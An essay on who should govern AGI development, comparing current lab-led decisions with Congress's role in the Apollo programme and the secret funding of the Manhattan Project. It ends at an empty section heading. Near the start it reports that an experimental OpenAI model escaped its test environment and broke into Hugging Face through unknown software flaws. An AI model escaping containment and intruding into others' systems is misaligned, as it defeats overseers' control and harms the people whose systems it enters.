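# Who should govern the development of AGI: companies, democratic publics or international bodies, and what the Apollo programme shows

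## What does it mean to govern the development of AGI, and who does so now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few private companies aim to build one, though no legislature asked them to. Should these companies also govern the work, or should elected governments, citizens or an international body do so? The people who run the companies raised this question years before most of the public had heard of AGI, and they have given several different answers.

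Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of principles from the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that only matched a competent office worker at most tasks would not meet this definition but would meet a less demanding one, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

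By December 2026 the leading models could do much more than converse. In July an experimental OpenAI model escaped its secure test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face through several previously unknown software flaws, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety* covers the interview in which he described the episode. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, though this is best treated as a claim until mathematicians have checked it. He also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that models may be close to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build more powerful successors without human involvement. Altman, writing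 on the same day as Amodei, still described superintelligence as a future development.

### Five decisions, and who takes them

Governing the development of AGI means making the decisions that shape it, or being able to overrule whoever makes them. The five most important decisions are what to build, how much to spend, how to do it safely, who benefits, and when to stop. Different people or institutions can make different decisions. For example, a safety inspector at a chemical works rules on how the plant runs but has no say in what it makes or who gets the profit. Company managers and their investors currently make most of the five decisions about AGI.

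Part of governing AGI is choosing what to build. ThePrint reported in June 2026 that Altman put an automated AI researcher first among his three main goals for OpenAI, and Efrati, in *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the ‘Light Cone’*, described superintelligence as Altman's "primary ambition". An AI that does AI research is also the most direct route to the self-improvement that worries Amodei, so choosing that goal creates a good part of the risk before anyone has written a safety rule.

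Private agreements also determine spending. According to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*, Altman put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than half of it in projects with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank.

OpenAI sets its own safety test for whether training may begin. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman said in September 2026 that the company now prepares "safety cases" (reasoned arguments that the risks are under control) before large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Managers also decide who oversees the work. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*, reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to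 concentrate on capital, supply chains and data centres. OpenAI has also acknowledged, in an essay summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Who benefits depends first on who owns and controls the company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a revised plan for its structure. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), the plan left Altman only partway to his goal of separating the business from the nonprofit that controls it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pushes “people-first” AI policy as scrutiny of leadership grows* lists a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour among the company's April 2026 proposals, which would distribute the benefits more widely. Managers can only propose a tax, since a legislature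 must enact it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a*, reported that some critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

Decisions to stop AI development have so far been temporary. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously called for a 60-day wait, and Landymore notes that he acknowledged the difference. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others kept releasing advanced models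 after their leaders had called for a slower pace.

Governments play some part in these decisions. The United States relies mainly on voluntary checks of new models before release, but Inc. Russia reports that in June 2026 it imposed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in a model called Fable, and that the company withdrew access to the model for a time. If that account is right, a state took the fifth decision for one product for a while, after the company had decided what to build and had built it.

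### Accountability and legitimacy

The complaint that nobody checks the labs is different from the complaint that nobody chose them, though the two are easily confused, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. The first is about accountability, which is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The second is about legitimacy, which is the accepted right to make decisions that bind others. A chief executive who answers to his shareholders is accountable to them, but they cannot give him the right to decide how much risk everybody else should bear. An elected government that works in secret has a right to decide because voters gave it one, but it is not accountable to them because they cannot judge what it did.

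OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 shows that a board can be charged with representing the public without being accountable to it. *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, an article in The Economist, explained that the company's charter told directors to represent the interests of "humanity" and gave investors no seat. Three of the six directors were co-founders and three were independent, and the public had elected none of them. Four of the six lost confidence in Altman and dismissed him. He was therefore accountable to the board, but it gave so little explanation that The Economist called its reasons murky, which suggests that the directors themselves answered to nobody in particular. Within days, Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and a workforce that the company could not replace had forced his return, according to *Artificial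 Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review. Power had passed to investors and staff, who did not claim to speak for the public.

Investors may well gain more influence over OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his* reports that by April 2026 some shareholders had begun to question privately whether Altman should lead the company through that sale. More investor influence would make OpenAI more accountable, but no more legitimate, unless one thinks that buying shares confers a right to decide for people who own none.

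### How the builders came to ask

Altman told the New Yorker in 2016, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory, that it was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained why from an outsider's point of view: "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Marcus reproduces the passage in *Sam Altman, then and now*, and a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis adds that Altman was reading James Madison's notes on the US Constitutional Convention for guidance on the transition.

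Altman's later proposals leave out the elected board but keep the idea behind it. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that major governments could set up a project which existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capability. They wrote that the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight". Later, in an interview with Debora Spar of Harvard Business School, reported by Confino (2024) in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*, Altman said: "In a well-functioning society this would be a government project." He added that, since no such project was happening, it was better for the work to go ahead as a private American one. He thus concedes that government has the better claim, but treats its failure to act as a reason for the company to continue.

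In the same interview he imagined an AI that would talk to billions of people about their values and look for a consensus. In a May 2025 letter to staff, published in Czech translation in Živě.cz's *Elon Musk se může radovat. OpenAI zůstane neziskovou organizací*, he recalled that many people around the young OpenAI had thought AI should stay with a few trusted people. He committed the company instead to "democratic" AI, by which he meant powerful tools for everyone and wide freedom in using them. The public's proposed role had changed from choosing the people who govern in 2016, to being consulted by a machine in 2024, to having access to the product in 2025. Wide access may be good, but a person can use ChatGPT every day without having any say in what OpenAI builds next.

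Altman returned to the rights of government in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use. As Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) summarised his position, a "democratically elected government" ranks above "unelected private companies", whereas Anthropic appears to see a moral duty to check the government where it conflicts with the company's mission. But Altman also promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal. In July he added that a few companies or individuals should not decide humanity's future with AI by themselves. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, he wrote on 30 November that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. OpenAI's accompanying essay did not say how society would decide, but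 it suggested a possible yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Amodei made a more conventional request the same day, for legislation on risk assessment, independent testing and oversight.

Critics have responded in different ways to the gap between such statements and the company's conduct. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, set the 2016 quotation beside OpenAI's announcement of a new safety committee in May 2024 and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world". The New Atlantis essay makes a more fundamental criticism. It imagines Thomas Newcomen, in 1712, calling a summit of monarchs and peasants to govern his new steam engine, and argues that they could not have deliberated about the industrial revolution because they could not have foreseen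 it. It also argues that democratic deliberation is slow and reactive, and that the open, democratic part of Altman's project is incompatible with its closed, autocratic part. The objection about speed is harder to answer than the comparison with Newcomen, which seems unfair in one respect, because his guests would have had no warning, while the builders of AGI have spent a decade announcing the upheaval they expect.

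### Three arrangements described in October 2026

In the week of 13 October 2026, Altman presented three possible arrangements to his staff. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes them as proposals the industry has discussed. According to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência*, The Information's original report of 19 October relied on unnamed people familiar with the conversation, so the details below are second-hand.

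- **An inspectorate.** An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors the use of nuclear energy, would audit the most powerful systems before release and track the world's use of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It would depend on the cooperation of every country that builds such systems, China included. Altman appeared to favour this option, which OpenAI had proposed publicly in 2023.
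- **A merger of labs.** Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had earlier floated an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states run together. The leading labs would combine, or work under one organisation, and it would supply models to member countries. With no rival to beat, the labs would lose a motive for releasing systems too early.
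- **One dominant developer.** Under the "Eliezer plan", which Altman named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single company would reach self-improving AI first, grow rich enough to outbid everyone and cut its rivals off from computing power. Altman's phrase was that it could "melt everyone else's GPUs", the specialised chips on which AI runs. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes his verdict: "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He reportedly included it for completeness.

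The three arrangements differ in how many of the five decisions they would move. An inspectorate would have a large say in safety and some power to stop a release, but would leave the aim, the budget and the profits to the companies. A merged organisation would have to settle the aim and the budget for everyone, and would partly settle who benefits by supplying models to member countries. A dominant developer would make all five decisions itself. As reported, none of the three gives a definite role to a legislature or a citizens' vote, although states would presumably back the inspectorate.

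OpenAI intends to choose which course to back within a year. Altman also told staff that the company could not let itself fall behind competitors, and complained that few of the existing proposals for limiting the speed of development were workable. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) presents it as a scaled-down version of the merger, but it looks more like an inspectorate without governments, since it would set standards for labs that continue to compete. Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would shield the three largest labs from smaller competitors.

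### The candidates, and why Apollo comes up

Companies could keep making the decisions and bind themselves through their boards, charters and shared standards. A state could regulate the labs, take a stake in them or run AGI development itself. Citizens could take part directly, for instance through assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. An international body could inspect labs in many countries, or build AGI on behalf of those countries.

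People who want elected governments to decide how AGI is developed cite the Apollo programme, in which the US space agency NASA first landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. They argue that a democracy chose, paid for and supervised this large technology project, and that it is therefore a precedent for taking AGI out of private hands.

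## How did Congress and the public take part in the Apollo programme?

Congress voted on Apollo's funding every year and could question the people who ran the programme. The White House chose the aim, NASA and its contractors made the engineering decisions, and ordinary citizens had almost no direct part. For most of the 1960s, a majority of Americans told pollsters that Apollo was not worth what it cost. There is better evidence that a democracy paid for Apollo than that it chose or supervised it.

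### What to build

NASA's engineers were aiming at the Moon before John F. Kennedy became president. When the agency's steering committee on human spaceflight first met in May 1959, Bruce Lundin of the Lewis Research Center argued that "our present goal should be for a manned lunar landing and return", according to NASA's documentary history. The goal became national policy two years later because Kennedy wanted a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

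A small group settled on the project in five weeks, mostly inside the executive branch. Kennedy ordered a review on 20 April 1961, soon after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and put his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, in charge of it. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* cites letters to Johnson from Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. In *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson (1961) told Kennedy on 28 April that a lunar landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the country could win. Officials from NASA and the Defense Department followed with a longer report on 8 May. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* explains that they preferred astronauts to machines for the impression astronauts would make, although many American scientists doubted the value of sending people.

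Kennedy proposed the Moon landing to a joint session of Congress on 25 May 1961. Astronomy's *May 25, 1961* (2026) lists economic recovery, job training, military reorganisation and fallout shelters among the speech's other subjects. Kennedy told Congress that no space project of the period would be "so difficult or expensive to accomplish", according to the Congressional Record passage reproduced in American Spacecraft.

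Congress supported Kennedy's goal through the budget. A committee of both chambers agreed on 19 July to the full $1.78 billion he had requested for NASA, according to Real Time 1960s' *Congress Backs Kennedy's Space Goal*. The JFK Library's list of the administration's legislation dates the resulting act to 21 July, eight weeks after the speech. The money covered all of NASA's work for a single year and was less than a tenth of what NASA later estimated Apollo alone would cost, so members accepted the goal without having to vote for its full cost.

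Johnson later denied that Apollo had ever been a national commitment, since "the program had to be justified and money appropriated year after year". Kennedy cared more about beating the Russians to the Moon than about exploring space. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) quotes a November 1962 recording in which he told James Webb, NASA's administrator, "I am not that interested in space." He said that only getting there ahead of the Russians could justify such "fantastic expenditures".

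### How much to spend

Congress pays for a federal programme in two steps, and NASA's budget had to pass both every year. An authorisation act permits the spending and sets a ceiling for each item and for the total. An appropriation act then supplies the actual money, which may be less than the ceiling. American Spacecraft's *Funding the Project*, a history of the budget for the Apollo launch site, follows the process from start to finish. For fiscal 1963, the year that began on 1 July 1962, it went roughly like this:

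1. The launch centre in Florida began estimating its needs in late 1960. NASA headquarters combined its request with those of the agency's other centres.
2. The Bureau of the Budget, which worked for the president, analysed NASA's total and included it in the president's own request. NASA's budget reached Congress in February 1962.
3. Committees held hearings. The House then authorised $3.67 billion by 343 votes to 0 and the Senate $3.75 billion by voice vote, and the two chambers settled on $3.74 billion.
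4. Congress passed a separate appropriation act.
5. The Bureau of the Budget released the money in instalments to NASA, which passed it on to the centres. One official said that he had never seen any arrive before October.

House members questioned NASA closely before that unanimous vote. In March 1962 Representative Olin Teague, one of NASA's strongest supporters in Congress, took his subcommittee to the launch site for a day. Members asked whether NASA should wait for atomic rockets before building, and whether a mobile launch system would save money. They were deliberately critical because they would have to defend the budget before the appropriations committee. A year later Representative Emilio Daddario demanded to know why the estimate for the main launch complex had risen from about $400 million to nearly $500 million. William Lilly, who managed the human spaceflight budget, eventually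 conceded, "I can't really give you a definitive answer," but Congress continued to fund the complex.

The Senate voted 83 to 12 against Senator William Proxmire's proposal for a commission to assess how the lunar programme was affecting the national supply of scientists.

### The dispute of 1963

Agreement broke down over the budget for fiscal 1964. Time's *Space Still Moonward Bound* reported that the House space committee cut $474 million from NASA's $5.7 billion request, with nearly half of the cut coming from human spaceflight. Many Republicans thought Apollo was distracting the country from military work in orbit. Former president Dwight Eisenhower said anyone who would spend $40 billion on a race for prestige was "nuts". Philip Abelson, a scientist at the Carnegie Institution, told senators that the rush to the Moon took researchers away from more important work. Scientific American's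 *Exploring Space Can Unite the U.S* describes unease in both parties, with Democrats wanting money for social problems and Republicans wanting a smaller budget.

The House authorised $5.35 billion in August by 248 votes to 125, compared with 343 to 0 in the earlier vote. Senator William Fulbright tried to cut the appropriation by 10 percent to leave more for education and welfare. He failed, but the Senate voted 40 to 39 for Proxmire's proposal to cut $90 million. Congress eventually appropriated $5.1 billion, $250 million below the ceiling it had set a few months before.

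Congress also attached a condition. In September Kennedy had suggested to the United Nations that Americans and Soviets might go to the Moon together. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-215* (1963) forbids NASA to spend the act's money on a landing with "any other country" "without consent of the Congress". Accounts often describe this as a ban on a joint landing with the Soviet Union, but the clause applies to all countries and lets Congress approve a joint landing. Johnson, who had become president after Kennedy's assassination in November, signed the act but objected to the clause. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, Johnson (1963) said that it would have no practical effect, since nobody could arrange a joint landing before the fiscal year ended, but that it was "undesirable in principle" because it limited the country's flexibility abroad.

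The same act gave Congress some control over the details of NASA's spending. NASA had to give both space committees thirty days' notice before it used research money for any building that cost more than $250,000, unless the committees agreed sooner. It could transfer no more than 5 percent of any appropriation to another.

Apollo came closest to a serious cut in June 1964, when Senator Fulbright proposed taking 10 percent, or $268 million, from the project itself. Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414* records the vote as 38 to 42, so three senators could have reversed the result by changing sides. Voteview's *88th Congress > House > Vote 144* lists three hours of House debate for that year's bill. Opposition in the House then faded for a time, and in May 1965 members backed NASA's authorisation by 389 to 11, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The First Major NASA Appropriation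 for the "Moonshot Program"*. H. R. Gross of Iowa was one of the few who wanted to pull back "on this moonshot business" until the country got its spending under control.

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.3 percent in 1965, according to Hsu's *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*. For fiscal 1968, Congress appropriated $511 million less for NASA than the president had requested, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

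| Fiscal year | Money for NASA | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | $1.78 billion authorised | JFK Library |
| 1963 | $3.74 billion authorised | JFK Library |
| 1964 | $5.10 billion appropriated | U.S. Congress |
| 1965 | $5.3 billion budget | Scientific American |
| 1966 | $5.18 billion authorised by the House | U.S. House of Representatives |
| 1968 | about $4.6 billion appropriated | Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences |

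Only $50 million of the 1968 cut fell on Apollo. According to a paper in the Richard Nixon Presidential Library, Congress mainly cut proposed new programmes, including Apollo Applications, which would have found further uses for the Apollo hardware. The same paper reports that between 1961 and 1968 Congress cut NASA's request by 10 percent or more only twice, in 1963 and 1967. Members were willing to pay for the Moon landing but not for what NASA wanted to do next.

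### How to do it safely

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight, now known as Apollo 1. Until then NASA and its contractors had decided what was safe. The fire led Congress to use legislative oversight, which is a legislature's power to demand documents, hear witnesses and investigate what an agency or company does.

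NASA investigated itself first. Webb appointed a review board the same day, led by the director of a NASA research centre, and five of the seven other members came from the agency. He argued that only people who knew the Apollo system could find the cause. Some people called for an independent congressional investigation, but the chairmen of both space committees agreed to defer public hearings until NASA had finished, according to Apollo Explorer. The Senate committee still questioned NASA officials twice in February, and it held five more hearings in April and May, after the board had reported. A House subcommittee ran a separate inquiry.

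According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, 1,500 people supported the board. It never identified the exact source of ignition, but thought an electrical arc was the most likely. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove and opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team stood by, and the first firemen arrived almost nine minutes after the alarm. The Senate committee judged the review objective because it criticised NASA so heavily, and blamed NASA's complacency on its long run of success.

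Congress also found out that NASA had not told it about a review of North American Aviation, the company that built the Apollo spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. Major General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had led the review in late 1965. The *Phillips Report* (1965) found that the projected cost of ten rocket stages had more than tripled and that important spacecraft deliveries were over a year late. NASA's inspectors were catching many faults that the company's own inspectors had missed. Phillips wrote to J. L. Atwood, the company's president, that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance". According to Time's *Space Blind Spot*, Phillips later testified that NASA was unhappy enough to consider taking some of the work away from the company.

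The space committees heard nothing about this for fourteen months. Then Senator Walter Mondale, acting on a reporter's tip, asked about the report at the hearing of 27 February 1967. NASA's witnesses replied that they knew of no such document. In April Atwood told the House subcommittee that Phillips had not given his company a copy of any report, although Phillips had enclosed ten copies of his "notes" with his letter to Atwood. By May the committee had obtained the report from an unofficial source, and the same witnesses were discussing the review in detail. Even Webb, NASA's head, was apparently unaware of the report until after the fire, according to NASA's introduction to the published text.

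NASA testified that the problems in the report had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy did not claim otherwise, but they pointed out that the burnt spacecraft had been on the production line while Phillips's team was inspecting the factory. They feared that, without the disaster, serious faults in management and quality control "might never have come to light". Mondale made a broader complaint, accusing NASA of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information". The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center considers the episode proof that NASA had failed to meet the requirement in its founding legislation to keep Congress fully informed.

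After the fire, NASA restricted flammable material in the cabin, which the committee thought the most important improvement, and developed a quick-opening hatch. It began treating every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It also set up a flight safety office independent of the flight programme's managers, and Congress required it by law to appoint an outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. In January 1968 the committee expected the first crewed flight to be 17 or 18 months late, and NASA's estimate of the cost of Apollo had risen by $472 million to $23.2 billion. The committee still recommended that NASA continue its effort to reach the Moon.

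Congress did less to ensure that NASA kept it informed. The full committee said that NASA should have told it about the contractor, but accepted Webb's view that some dealings with companies should not be made public. Brooke and Percy wanted firmer rules. They suggested that NASA report any contract above about $20 million that was heading for a 15 percent overrun, and any contractor whose failures called for a special review like Phillips's. Mondale saw no sign that NASA intended to change its practices.

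### Who benefited, and when it stopped

Members of Congress had considerable influence over who benefited from Apollo spending. *Public Law 88-369* (U.S. Congress, 1964), the authorisation act for fiscal 1965, lists NASA's construction money by place, including $87 million for the launch centre in Florida, $24 million for Houston, $15 million for Huntsville in Alabama and $10 million for a new electronics centre near Boston. By NASA's count, the programme employed 400,000 Americans at one point. This spending gave many districts a reason to keep Apollo going, regardless of what their voters thought about going to the Moon.

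Congress also decided how private investors could profit from space. In 1962 it created a company to run communications satellites under federal regulation. It reserved half of the voting stock for communications firms and half for the public, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. The following year Congress barred NASA from doing satellite work that benefited only one private organisation, unless that organisation repaid the cost.

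Elected politicians limited Apollo years before it ended, mainly by refusing to pay for more hardware. Gangale (2026), in *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond*, argues that Congress was unwilling to buy more than the original fifteen Saturn V rockets because it had the Vietnam War to pay for. He dates the peak of NASA's appropriations to fiscal 1966, although the figures above suggest that 1965 was slightly higher. Either way, the decline began well before Richard Nixon, whom people often blame for ending Apollo, took office in 1969. NASA later gave up two planned missions to free money for the Space Shuttle, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

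### What the public thought

Roger Launius, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, tested the belief that Americans had loved Apollo by comparing polls over time. He used surveys by Gallup, Harris and several news organisations from NASA's historical archive. He found that throughout the 1960s, 45 to 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. In every poll but one, a majority thought Apollo was not worth its cost. The exception came around the first landing in July 1969, when 53 percent said the result justified the expense. A majority supported government funding to send astronauts to the Moon in only one poll, in October 1965.

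Launius warns that answers about space funding are "extremely sensitive to question wording". In the summer of 1965, only a third of people wanted to cut the space budget. That share rose to 40 percent over the next three and a half years, still below the range he gives for people who thought spending was too high. He also reports that about 80 percent have been content with the existing level of funding since 1965, apart from a dip in the early 1970s. These results are hard to reconcile unless people respond differently to the words "too much", "cut" and "worth the cost".

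A New Atlantis essay on six decades of space polling gives another reason for caution. Most of the questions gave the programme's cost as $4 billion a year, and the May 1961 Gallup poll suggests that support was about twice as high when the cost wasn't mentioned. Mentioning the cost does not explain all of the opposition, since in July 1967 more people opposed the programme than supported it even without hearing the cost. Arguably, it is also more misleading to leave the cost out of the question.

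The public cared less about the race to the Moon than Kennedy did. In 1964, 26 percent wanted to "go all out" to beat the Russians there, and a year later 4 percent put winning that race among their top three priorities for government. In a 1965 Harris poll that compared the space programme with other uses of the money, 51 to 58 percent preferred the alternative in each case. The goodwill of July 1969 did not last. By April 1970, 39 percent thought the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 56 percent did not. Approval later rose to 47 percent in 1979 and 77 percent in 1989, according to Scientific American. People looking back on a success may have remembered its cost less clearly.

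The day before Apollo 11 launched in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a group of poor families, with mules and wagons, to the launch site. They protested that the country could reach the Moon while its own people went hungry. Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, came out to meet them, and the launch went ahead the next day. Abernathy could embarrass the government and get a hearing, but neither he nor the families had a vote on the budget.

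### Did Americans consent to Apollo?

There is a good case that the public took part in the Apollo programme through Congress. In a representative democracy, voters choose people to decide on their behalf, and those people need not follow every poll. Members of Congress had to renew the programme each year in public, and opponents could force a vote. Members knew what they were paying for, unlike most of those who had funded the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Their support weakened over time, from a House vote of 389 to 11 for fiscal 1966 to one for fiscal 1969 with 262 members in favour and more than a hundred against. The Vietnam War and the needs of the cities probably had as much to do with that decline as the polls, but it is a legislature's job to weigh such claims against each other.

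The case against treating Apollo as a democratic choice is that a few officials picked the goal in five weeks, and Congress accepted it eight weeks after Kennedy's speech by approving one year's budget. By the time the serious argument began, in 1963, NASA had contractors and construction sites across the country, and stopping would have meant writing off what it had already spent. Launius calls the public's response "general acquiescence", which is weaker than consent, because people may acquiesce in something they dislike if they see no way to stop it.

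On balance, Congress gave real consent to the spending, which gave Apollo a legitimacy that an unelected board could not have supplied. Consent to the aim was weaker, because members approved a choice the president had already announced and the public had no separate say. Congress was weakest at supervision. It had all the legal powers it needed to hold NASA to account for its contractor, but Mondale could ask about the Phillips report only because a reporter had told him it existed.

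## Who controlled the Manhattan Project and the atom after the war?

President Franklin Roosevelt and a few officials and officers controlled the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congress funded the work, but hardly any members knew what it was for. After the war, Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian agency and set up a congressional committee with unusual power over that agency. The committee was much better informed than members had been during the war, but it was also eager for more bombs and reactors. Eventually the public stopped trusting the agency to judge whether nuclear power was safe.

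### Who decided to build the bomb

From December 1941, a five-person Top Policy Group was mainly responsible for broad decisions about uranium. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime research, Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to make the material for a bomb. Bush's report to him had itemised $500 million of the cost, but according to Atomic Archive the government eventually invested more than $2 billion. Congress did not debate whether the country should build such a weapon.

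The army ran the project through a new branch of its Corps of Engineers, the Manhattan District, under General Leslie Groves. The district formed its own security section soon after June 1942, and army intelligence lent it an officer for counterintelligence, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Secrecy was strict, but information still leaked. Aftergood (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, reports that the project led to more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures, and argues that in several respects the project became the template for the secret government programmes of the Cold War. Soviet intelligence had sources inside the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, so by early 1945 it knew far more about the weapon than almost any member of Congress.

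### How the money got through Congress

The War Department funded the Manhattan Project from two broad headings in its budget, the appropriation for the Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". Members of Congress could not tell from either name that the money was for a new kind of weapon.

Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, supervised the Expediting Production money. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), he called getting funds from Congress while protecting the secret a "constant problem". When the department needed more money, he and Marshall spoke off the record to a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session. They mentioned the project in general terms and explained that it was why the requests were so large.

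A few congressional leaders heard much more. In February 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush told Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, and the House party leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin, that the army was building an atomic bomb, that Germany might be ahead, and that the work needed more money. Four senior senators heard a similar account in June. Seven of the 531 members of Congress, or eight by some counts, now knew what they were funding. The leaders agreed to get the money through without a public explanation. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, they told other members that the items were part of the war effort and beyond questioning. Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb in 1944 without realising it, as Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* explains. That is about $12 billion in today's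 money.

Harry Truman was the senator best placed to find out, as he had led a special committee investigating the defence programme since 1941. Accounts differ on what caught his attention, though they may both be right. The Nuclear Museum says that he noticed millions of dollars going into Expediting Production with no further explanation. OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a history from the US Energy Department, says that in June 1943 his committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium works. Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, and said that he didn't need to know anything more about the plant's purpose.

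Patterson recalled that the committee also decided at one point to visit Pasco, and that the War Department refused to allow it. Truman became vice-president in January 1945, and still nobody told him about the bomb. He received a full account only on 25 April, thirteen days after Roosevelt died and he became president.

By then other members of Congress had become harder to put off. About 120,000 people were working on the project, and members were hearing about it from their constituents, who passed on rumours of waste and expensive housing. In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other army money into Expediting Production. He said the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, declined to answer several other questions, and met no opposition.

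Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, objected. He had tried to visit the project a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson scolded Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. He then told the three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other highly qualified people supported it and that the country's most capable companies were doing the work. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

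A House debate on the subcommittee's report was due within days, so Engel had some leverage. Taber and Wigglesworth, both friendly to the department, suggested showing him roughly how much had been spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he believed it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed a tour for two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion". A small group of House members visited the Tennessee plants that spring.

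The episode shows how much Congress could achieve by threatening to make trouble over money. Engel could force the department to account for roads and houses, but he could not find out what they were for. In defence of the arrangement, the country was at war, and elected leaders of both parties had agreed to it on their colleagues' behalf. Their agreement gave the spending some legitimacy but did little for accountability, because members who did not know about the bomb could not ask whether it was worth the money, and voters could not judge their members for funding it.

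### What became of the scientists' objections

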